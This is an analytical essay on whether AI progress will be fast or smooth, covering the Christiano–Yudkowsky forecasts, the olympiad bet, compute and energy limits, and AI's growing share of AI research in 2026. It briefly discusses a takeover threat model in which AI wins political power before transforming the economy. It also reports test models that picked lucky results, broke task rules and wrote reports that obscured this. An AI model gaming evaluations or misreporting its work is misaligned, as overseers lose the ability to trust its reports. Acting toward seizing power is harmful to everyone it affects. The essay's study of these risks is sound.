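Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky forecast these measures. In 2021 Christiano said he expected AI to improve "relatively continuously and predictably", and the last five years fit "continuously" better than "predictably". Faster progress is not evidence against his view, because a slow takeoff also requires progress to speed up before AI transforms the world. Yudkowsky said that trends might continue or might break, and that both men would forecast the near future by extending straight lines. Christiano complained that this let Yudkowsky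 avoid being wrong. He argued that if Yudkowsky expected more breaks than he did, Yudkowsky should give any particular trend a lower chance of staying smooth, and they could bet on the difference.

### The olympiad bet

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano found something to bet on in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six very hard problems. Yudkowsky suspected that AI's ability to prove theorems could advance quickly if people put more effort into it. He said he wouldn't be at all surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and an AI gold medal in 2024. Christiano first gave that about a 1 percent chance, then perhaps 2 percent. His median guess was that in five years AI would solve only a tenth of the kind of problems considered for the olympiad, excluding geometry and some inequalities.

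Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning olympiad gold by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more. Christiano put it below 4 percent, then raised his estimate to 8 percent after looking at old problems and the scores needed for a medal. He kept his estimate at 4 percent for an AI that could solve the hardest problem in one of the olympiads held by then.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Yudkowsky had forecast the medal more accurately than Christiano. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, which Christiano had thought less likely than a gold medal.

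Yudkowsky gave an AI winning the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the win should double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Had no AI won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1. Christiano knew that one bet could not settle much. He imagined eight bets on which he said 4 percent and Yudkowsky said 12. If none of the eight events happened, the odds would shift toward Christiano by a factor of two, and if one did, they would shift toward Yudkowsky by about 1.5. Christiano could also claim a factor of about two from AI companies' revenue, though that figure was probably too generous to him.

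The result is even weaker evidence about smoothness, because the gold medal came early but not suddenly. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points at the 2024 olympiad, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. Christiano was wrong about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but that doesn't show he was wrong about whether it would improve in steps. He had said he couldn't forecast the speed by extending a trend, because the field was too young and the date too far away.

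Yudkowsky also imagined Christiano excusing a jump in theorem proving afterwards by saying that little money had gone into it. That would have been fair in 2021, since companies had little reason to pay for olympiad proofs. But the systems that won gold in 2025 grew out of large language models, the most crowded part of AI. The medal counts as a surprise in a neglected field if we define the field as theorem proving, but in a crowded one if we define it as AI.

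The reader who wrote about new ideas had objected to the whole theory because, after a small group makes a big breakthrough with a new technology, a defender of Christiano can always say that the group was alone in its field. Christiano replied that he would be surprised if a technology few people were working on suddenly overtook the best existing one at anything people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. His prediction is a much better test of the theory, because people can choose what to measure before the breakthrough.

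### World output

Christiano tests takeoff speed with a very broad measure, world output. He counts takeoff as slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Output still grows by about 3 percent a year, so it has risen by roughly 13 percent over the last four years.

If AI has added anything to the growth of world output, the effect is too small to see. Even if AI raised American GDP by 1 percent, world output would rise by only about 0.25 percent, because the United States produces about a quarter of it. For world output to double in four years, it would have to grow about 19 percent every year.

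This makes it harder to expect both a slow takeoff and very powerful AI within a few years, though it doesn't show that Christiano was wrong, because his test compares two doublings that haven't happened. Suppose world output first doubles in a single year in 2030. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must already have doubled over a four-year period ending by the end of 2029. If it grows 3 percent in 2026, it could still double by growing 15 percent in 2027, 30 percent in 2028 and 40 percent in 2029, but that would require the growth rate to rise fivefold in 2027. If growth stays ordinary until 2028 and superintelligence arrives by 2030, the takeoff will be fast by Christiano's definition, however smooth the curves of AI capability look.

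### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also worked on AI Impacts' study of jumps, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. More capable AI leads to both that point and faster growth, but he sees no reason they should come at the same time.

He gives several ways in which the point of no return could come first. Winning a political struggle may take different skills from running an economy, and AI might acquire those skills earlier. Winning may also take far fewer copies of the AI. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth it as the secret adviser of a political faction, but AI can't replace millions of workers until it is cheaper than they are. Taking power may also be faster than changing an economy, since factories and new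 products take years to build, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two. Governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it is never used in the wider economy. Or AI might only need to persuade officials to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers.

Kokotajlo uses European empire as a historical example. By 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, yet world output still seemed close to its ancient trend. An observer watching only world output would not have noticed the change until much of the conquest was over.

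One reply was that anyone looking at the right countries could have seen the change much earlier. Britain's population grew about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate was far above the historical norm. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times, while the usual estimates are closer to 50. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced country would be a better guide than the world's, and that the value of AI companies would be better still, though he thought neither was good. He also accepted that his example supported him less than he had thought.

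His main argument still holds despite that concession. AI might become dangerous before it raises output, and Yudkowsky expected much the same for a different reason, regulation. But the point of no return would be a worse test of takeoff than output, because people might recognise it only years afterwards, if at all. Output also has a true scale, in that twice as much output means something definite, and Lewis finds no such scale in any measure of AI ability. Rapid growth in output would show that AI was transforming the world, but AI could also be about to transform it while growth was still ordinary.

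### Whether spending deserves the credit

Spending on AI has risen enormously, and AI has improved without a jump as large as the one nuclear weapons brought. We can't know whether the spending prevented such a jump, because we can't observe a world where people spent little on AI. The available comparisons are much weaker evidence, and not all of them support Christiano's view.

The first comparison is with AI's own past. AI Impacts looked at the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found none in image recognition when AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular, won a major competition in 2012, although it had only two earlier years of results to compare. So AI was already improving fairly smoothly when the field was small and had little money. Go is the main exception,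 because a large laboratory entered a neglected field and built AlphaGo. If chess and image recognition are more typical than Go, progress might have stayed smooth without hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

A second comparison is between kinds of task. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which AI companies have worked especially hard to improve. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, followed a straight line. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on that setting. The comparison does not support the idea that more effort makes progress steadier, because the trend was straightest where companies had made the least effort. However, Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning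 models, so it may have missed a break.

Spending probably did make progress smoother, but in a simpler way than Christiano describes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that more computing power contributed more to the models' gains than better algorithms did. Companies have added computing power at a fairly regular pace, which should make progress fairly regular too. Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Christiano argues instead that investors use up the easy improvements before anyone can make them all at once.

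Having several rich competitors may matter more for smooth progress than the total they spend. OpenAI's pretraining stalled for almost three years, and Anthropic sped up about a year after OpenAI did, yet the best available model kept improving. If there had been only one company, each of those delays would have shown up in the overall trend. Part of Christiano's prediction was that many groups would invest, and that this would stop any one of them from getting far ahead.

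Smooth progress could also attract spending, rather than result from it. Another reader of the 2021 debate suggested that people crowd into a field because it offers many small, profitable improvements. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need fields that received money for a reason unrelated to how smoothly they were progressing, such as a war or a prize. Two examples are the Manhattan Project and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for which the Daily Mail had offered a large cash prize. Both produced jumps of more than a century's progress. But they come from a list of jumps, which would leave out a wartime project that made only steady progress.

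## How a jump could still happen despite heavy spending

Heavy spending might keep AI progress smooth for years and still fail to prevent a jump near AGI. Most of the money could go to a kind of AI that doesn't lead to AGI. Spending also can't keep growing at its present rate, and AI may eventually do so much of the research that investors' money matters less.

### Where a field begins and ends

The reader who objected to Christiano's theory in 2021 used the Wright brothers to show that, as with the olympiad medals, we can place a jump in a neglected field or a crowded one depending on how broadly we define the field. Hardly anyone was working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wrights started, but flight as a whole was fairly crowded, because other people were improving balloons and airships.

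One answer was that progress should be jumpier in narrow fields than in broad ones, because a broad field averages over many narrow ones. If one of a hundred equally important technologies becomes ten times better in a year and the rest stand still, the average rises by only 9 percent. The reader found this helpful but pointed out that technologies are not equally important. Nuclear weapons may have been a small jump in military technology as a whole but had an outsized effect.

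Christiano relied more on scale, arguing that as a field grows, the largest thing that can appear without warning becomes smaller relative to the field. He thought most apparent surprises in a big field came from private projects that might do 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, and that even these were becoming rare.

The reader also doubted that money is the right thing to measure. If physicists worried that a particle collider might create a black hole, they would settle the question by studying the physics, not by calculating the collider's cost as a share of world output. Likewise, how much a cheap AI system could do depends on how intelligence works. Christiano answered that he was predicting fairly continuous performance, not safety, and he still gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to the kind of sudden takeoff Yudkowsky imagined.

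Total spending on AI is therefore reassuring only if enough of it goes to the method that leads to AGI.

### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much companies spend on them. He expects somebody to find a different learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's, that can go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability with very little computing power and very little further research.

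His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same layout, and he thinks they all run one general learning algorithm. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in our small genome. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so AI researchers have yet to find at least one powerful learning algorithm.

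Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system of this kind from scratch would take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card has, and a thousandth or less of what GPT-4 took. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million. A thousandth of that would be $40,000, which tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford. Byrnes expects getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take at most two years and up to 30 person-years of work, compared with millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. He guesses that this will happen in 5 to 25 years.

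He thinks the last stretch is so short because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful quickly but, he thinks, keeps them near what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go. By the time it understood the world as well as people do, its developers would have solved the hard problems, and a little more training would take it past us.

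Success with language models would make the new method harder to notice, because a brain-like system can't attract much money or attention until it does something that language models can't. Its developers would also need so little money that they would feel little pressure to sell an early version. Christiano expects weaker versions to transform the world first because somebody would profit from them, but Byrnes expects nobody to bother selling them.

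Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they became possible, but he lists exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. These are weak examples, since nobody was spending billions of dollars to improve suitcases. His argument from the cortex is stronger, but it shows only that a better algorithm exists, not that the algorithm will need little compute when people first get it to work or that its early versions will be useless.

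### Whether weaker versions would come first

A commenter on Byrnes's essay expected early versions of the new method to be inefficient, so somebody would first make it work on a very large cluster of chips. The commenter thought that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use far more hardware to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. People might also combine an early version with language models, so its gains would add to an existing trend. The commenter noted that a 30-page guide could cover the core of a modern language model, but researchers still needed years of work to get this far.

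The commenter also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero, estimating that strongly superhuman Go play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power as play at a skilled human's level. Closing that gap would take a long time if the system already used a large share of the world's chips. For Byrnes's $40,000 system, it would cost at most $12 million, and the chips could be rented. So Byrnes and the commenter disagree mainly about how much hardware the first useful version will need.

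Byrnes replied that mixing in imitation would probably make a brain-like system worse. He compared it to installing a module in a person's brain that made her repeat whatever she heard, whether or not she understood it. Another commenter pointed out that evolution improves brains in small steps, each useful on its own, which suggests a partial copy should be useful too. But people might not copy the parts in the order they evolved, and a partial copy might then be useless.

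A different reply is that such a project would be hard to hide. An AI that learns by trial and error has to find out whether its attempts succeeded, which may take a lot of resources from the start. For instance, it may have to run a company to learn whether it can. This is a good reason to doubt that a group could secretly build an AI with a wide range of practical skills. The argument is weaker for programming, mathematics and hacking, where a computer can check many attempts privately and with few resources. These skills are among the most important for improving AI.

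The commenter put the chance of Byrnes's most extreme scenario at about 3 percent, defining it as a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips, or the equivalent, going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks. The commenter gave about a 10 percent chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI could fully automate AI research. This second possibility deserves more attention, because a new method could appear inside a company that already owns enormous data centres, so the method would not need to work on only a few chips.

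Alternatives to language models do receive some money. Byrnes mentions decades of work and billions of dollars spent on understanding the cortex, though that is far less than the roughly $540 billion that four companies are putting into AI infrastructure this year. 80,000 Hours says AI researchers are concentrating on the main weaknesses of current systems, including their inability to learn from little data or to keep learning after training. A company working on those problems should at least recognise a better solution when someone publishes one.

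Byrnes says the researchers doing this work mostly experiment with small models and put their papers and code online. The earliest warning might therefore be a published method that learns new skills from much less data or computing power than a language model needs, especially if its advantage grew as the system got larger. But most promising small experiments never lead to anything, and Byrnes expects the important work to look like just another niche subfield. If the group developing the method kept its results private, outsiders might see nothing until researchers began to change jobs or a large laboratory started using its chips for the new method.

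### Limits on chips, electricity and money

Spending on today's methods will have to slow down even if those methods are the right ones. 80,000 Hours says the computing power available for AI is growing about threefold a year, and expects that growth to hit several limits between about 2028 and 2032.

| Limit | Where it stands | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factories | AI chips already use about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity | Much higher investment by TSMC, which spent only $150 billion in the last five years |
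| Machines for making chips | ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced machines, may be able to support growth in world chip output of only 20% a year from 2029 | Trillions of dollars of AI revenue |
| Electricity | AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and would need 40% after another tenfold increase | AI companies could pay two or three times today's price |
| Researchers | OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025 | AI that can do research |

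AI chip production has grown faster than chip production overall because it took over factory capacity that used to make phone processors. Half of that capacity already goes to AI, so this can continue for only one more doubling. After that, growth depends on new factories. If world chip output grew 20 percent a year and each year's chips were 30 percent better, computing power would grow by about 56 percent a year, compared with 200 percent now.

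Money is a softer limit. Companies are already building data centres that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's computing power by 2028, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. The leading AI companies' revenue has reached about $100 billion a year and has been growing 5.5-fold a year in 2026. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion in under three years, which might be enough to pay for the increase. One more year would bring it to about half of today's world output, so either revenue growth slows by around 2030 or AI transforms the economy.

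A projection of capital spending gives a similar date. The four largest companies spend about half a percent of world output on AI infrastructure. If that spending kept growing 75 percent a year, it would pass 10 percent of world output by 2032. Total world investment, including houses, roads and factories, is only about a quarter of output, so AI would by then be displacing a great deal of other investment.

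These dates are rough, because high profits would encourage people to find ways around the limits. But steady growth so far doesn't mean the limits are distant. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall caused by chips or energy unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends yet, but we wouldn't expect any flattening before a limit took effect.

Once the limits take effect, progress should slow without stopping. 80,000 Hours estimates that advances that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly. AGI would then become less likely in any given year. Christiano argues in a comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* that takeoff should be slower if AI becomes transformative only after investment is too large to grow quickly.

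Slower growth in spending leaves less room for a sudden rush of money, but it would give whoever has a new idea a longer lead. More computing power and better algorithms have together multiplied the effective computing power behind the largest models by about 12 each year. At that rate, a method that made training ten times more efficient would put its owner about 11 months ahead. If computing power and algorithms each improved by only 50 percent a year, the same method would put its owner almost three years ahead.

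### A levelling-off and a crash

If spending levels off because chips or power stations are scarce, the existing chips will stay in use. A group with a new method would have to outbid the customers already using them, which takes money and attracts attention. If spending collapses because investors lose confidence, chips could become very cheap.

Few of the chips would sit idle for long, since an owner who has already paid for a chip does better to rent it out at any price above its running cost. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of AI, so rents could fall a long way. If the rent for a chip fell from $2 an hour to 25 cents, a group with $40 million could rent computing power that would previously have cost $320 million.

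A crash would be most dangerous if it also persuaded people that AGI had been hype. Investors might then ignore the early signs of a better method, as in Christiano's "dry tinder", even though the chips to run it were already available. They would invest again only after somebody had a spectacular result. Recognition, the first link in Christiano's chain, would have failed after several years in which people did see AGI coming.

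There are reasons to doubt this. Cheap chips would be available to the large laboratories too, and they would have more experienced researchers than a newcomer. A crash would cut the budgets of people looking for new methods along with everyone else's. It wouldn't undo the research that companies had finished, so the easy improvements would already have been made. The stock of chips would also lose value every year. If servers last about six years, few would still be running when a method arrived ten years after the crash.

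A war over Taiwan would instead raise chip prices. TSMC makes all the world's leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. 80,000 Hours notes that in February 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance of an invasion before 2030. If an invasion destroyed the factories, the chips already in data centres would become scarcer and more valuable. Governments might then spend far more on AI and on new factories at home, but for a few years they could buy little extra computing power.

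The rental price of chips would probably be the first public sign of which kind of slowdown was happening. Rents and waiting times would rise in a shortage, as the supply of computing power grew more slowly. In a crash, rents would fall towards running costs and companies would cancel orders. Orders for chip-making machines would also fall in a crash, but more slowly, because manufacturers plan factories years ahead.

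### AI that does AI research

Companies now turn money into progress by buying chips and hiring researchers. If AI could do the researchers' work, each better model would help produce the next one sooner, and the number of researchers would no longer depend on how many people a company could hire. 80,000 Hours thinks this could compress three to five years of progress into less than one year. One company could therefore pull ahead of the others even if investors had already funded every promising line of research.

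Christiano explains in his comment under the post on slow takeoff why AI might speed up AI research before it had much effect elsewhere. Even in ten or twenty years, perhaps only the equivalent of a few million people would be working on AI. If half of all AI labour went back into AI research, progress would speed up noticeably once AI did as much work as millions of people. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to do as much work as billions.

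He also considers a simple case in which AI and people can do exactly the same work, so world output is the sum of what each produces. Suppose AI's output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI's output grew from almost nothing to match people's, which roughly doubled world output. With a little ordinary growth as well, this takeoff barely counts as slow.

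If AI's output grows much faster than that, the takeoff fails the test. If it grew 5.5-fold a year, as the leading companies' revenue does now, the one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI was producing only about 29 percent as much as people. Ignoring growth in what people produce, world output would have risen by only about 29 percent over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast even though nothing had jumped.

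Christiano expects the real takeoff to be slower than in this example, because people and AI working together should produce more than the sum of what each could alone. Doubling the number of researchers also doesn't double their results if they must share the same computers. Even so, he raised his estimate of the chance of a takeoff that counts as fast by the output test from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Nearly all of that was for takeoffs close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10 percent to a more abrupt kind.

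The work that AI can't do may limit the feedback even if AI is very good at the rest. If programmers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, they finish their work only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double their speed. According to The Decoder, human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Experiments also take computing power, so the limits on chips would still matter if AI designed the experiments.

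### How much research AI did in 2026

In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company used a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. "Leads" means level 4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90 percent of the work was at that level or higher. No area of research had reached level 5.

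The 26 percent figure doesn't mean that Claude made Anthropic's research 26 percent faster or chose a quarter of the research questions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI's work. Still, if the company applied the same method in both months, a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large to dismiss as rating error.

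If the tasks that Claude led had previously taken a quarter of people's time and then took none, the company would have worked about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks would raise that figure, and the time people spent supervising would lower it. Anthropic's own judgment in August was similar. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

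Claude also seems to be getting better at deciding what to do next, which is harder to automate than writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment based on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched a human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But small errors add up over a long project, so a good record on single steps doesn't show that a model can run the whole project.

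Epoch AI tested AI on whole projects and found it much less capable. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. The models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and analyse the results.

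On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Owen and Bye accounted for this and excluded the parts that broke the task's rules. Fable's method gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and picked lucky results, and their reports made this hard to notice. Researchers would have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time AI saved.

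Newer models whose training data probably described the human method did better but still didn't match it. This suggests that the models had trouble both thinking of an idea and carrying it out. But the test covers a single invention, and each model had a tiny budget compared with a large company's. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

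The paper *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar weakness. Researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors, who judged the answers, rejected both. The AI as Normal Technology essay about this work attributes the failures to a lack of creativity and judgment. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

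These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure. Much of a company's research is engineering that somebody has already specified, and AI can lead that work while being poor at inventing methods. Companies would then get faster until they ran short of good human ideas. This acceleration without an explosion fits the evidence from 2026 best. The situation could change quickly, since AI's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and nobody knows whether AI will improve at inventing methods too.

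AIs doing research might also find the kind of algorithm that Byrnes describes. He expected language models to help only as a search engine or a programming tool does. That forecast already looks too low, because in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems. A new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, but a company could give thousands of agents the task of designing one. If they succeeded, data centres built for language models could run the new algorithm immediately.

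### Models that outsiders cannot see

People outside a company usually judge its progress by the models it releases. If its best model is unreleased and helping to build the next one, they are judging by an older model. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 open mathematical problems. This gave outsiders some idea of what the model could do, but only because OpenAI chose to publish. If the model had been equally good at improving AI, the company would have had a commercial reason to say less.

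METR (2026) calls acceleration in capabilities a lagging measure of how much AI is helping with research, since people can observe it only once a better model exists. They must then work out how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from human researchers or extra computing power. Accounts of what AI contributed are available earlier, but METR warns that they favour successes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

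Like a lead over rivals, a delay in releasing models matters more when AI improves faster. At the recent rate of improvement, a company that held its models back for six months would have one with a time horizon about three times as long as the best public model's. If AI research progressed four times as fast, the same delay would lead to a hundredfold difference.

Heavy spending has so far limited secrecy, because companies that need revenue have to sell what they build, which shows customers what it can do. A company that expected its AI to produce the next breakthrough might prefer to use its chips for research and sell less. It would need large reserves or patient investors, but it would no longer have to show customers its best work. Competitors might not know how far behind they were, so they would have less reason to respond.

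Outside evaluators can shorten the delay, but they also depend on the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to nonpublic information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR on points they can't check. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even people with inside access may not be sure how fast a company's research is speeding up.

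Governments and investors may also disagree about published figures. Anthropic released its estimate for Claude the same week that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman were urging slower development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for new rules and dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax".

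The earliest sign that AI was replacing money as the main driver of progress would appear inside a company, when its researchers began to get results faster than extra staff and chips could explain. The first sign outsiders saw might be a company's report that AI had reached level 5 in some area of research, or that a growing share of its computing power was going to its own agents instead of to customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on AI's share of research and on the use of computing power. Another possible sign would be a company that kept buying chips but stopped releasing its best models, although it might only be holding back models it considered unsafe.
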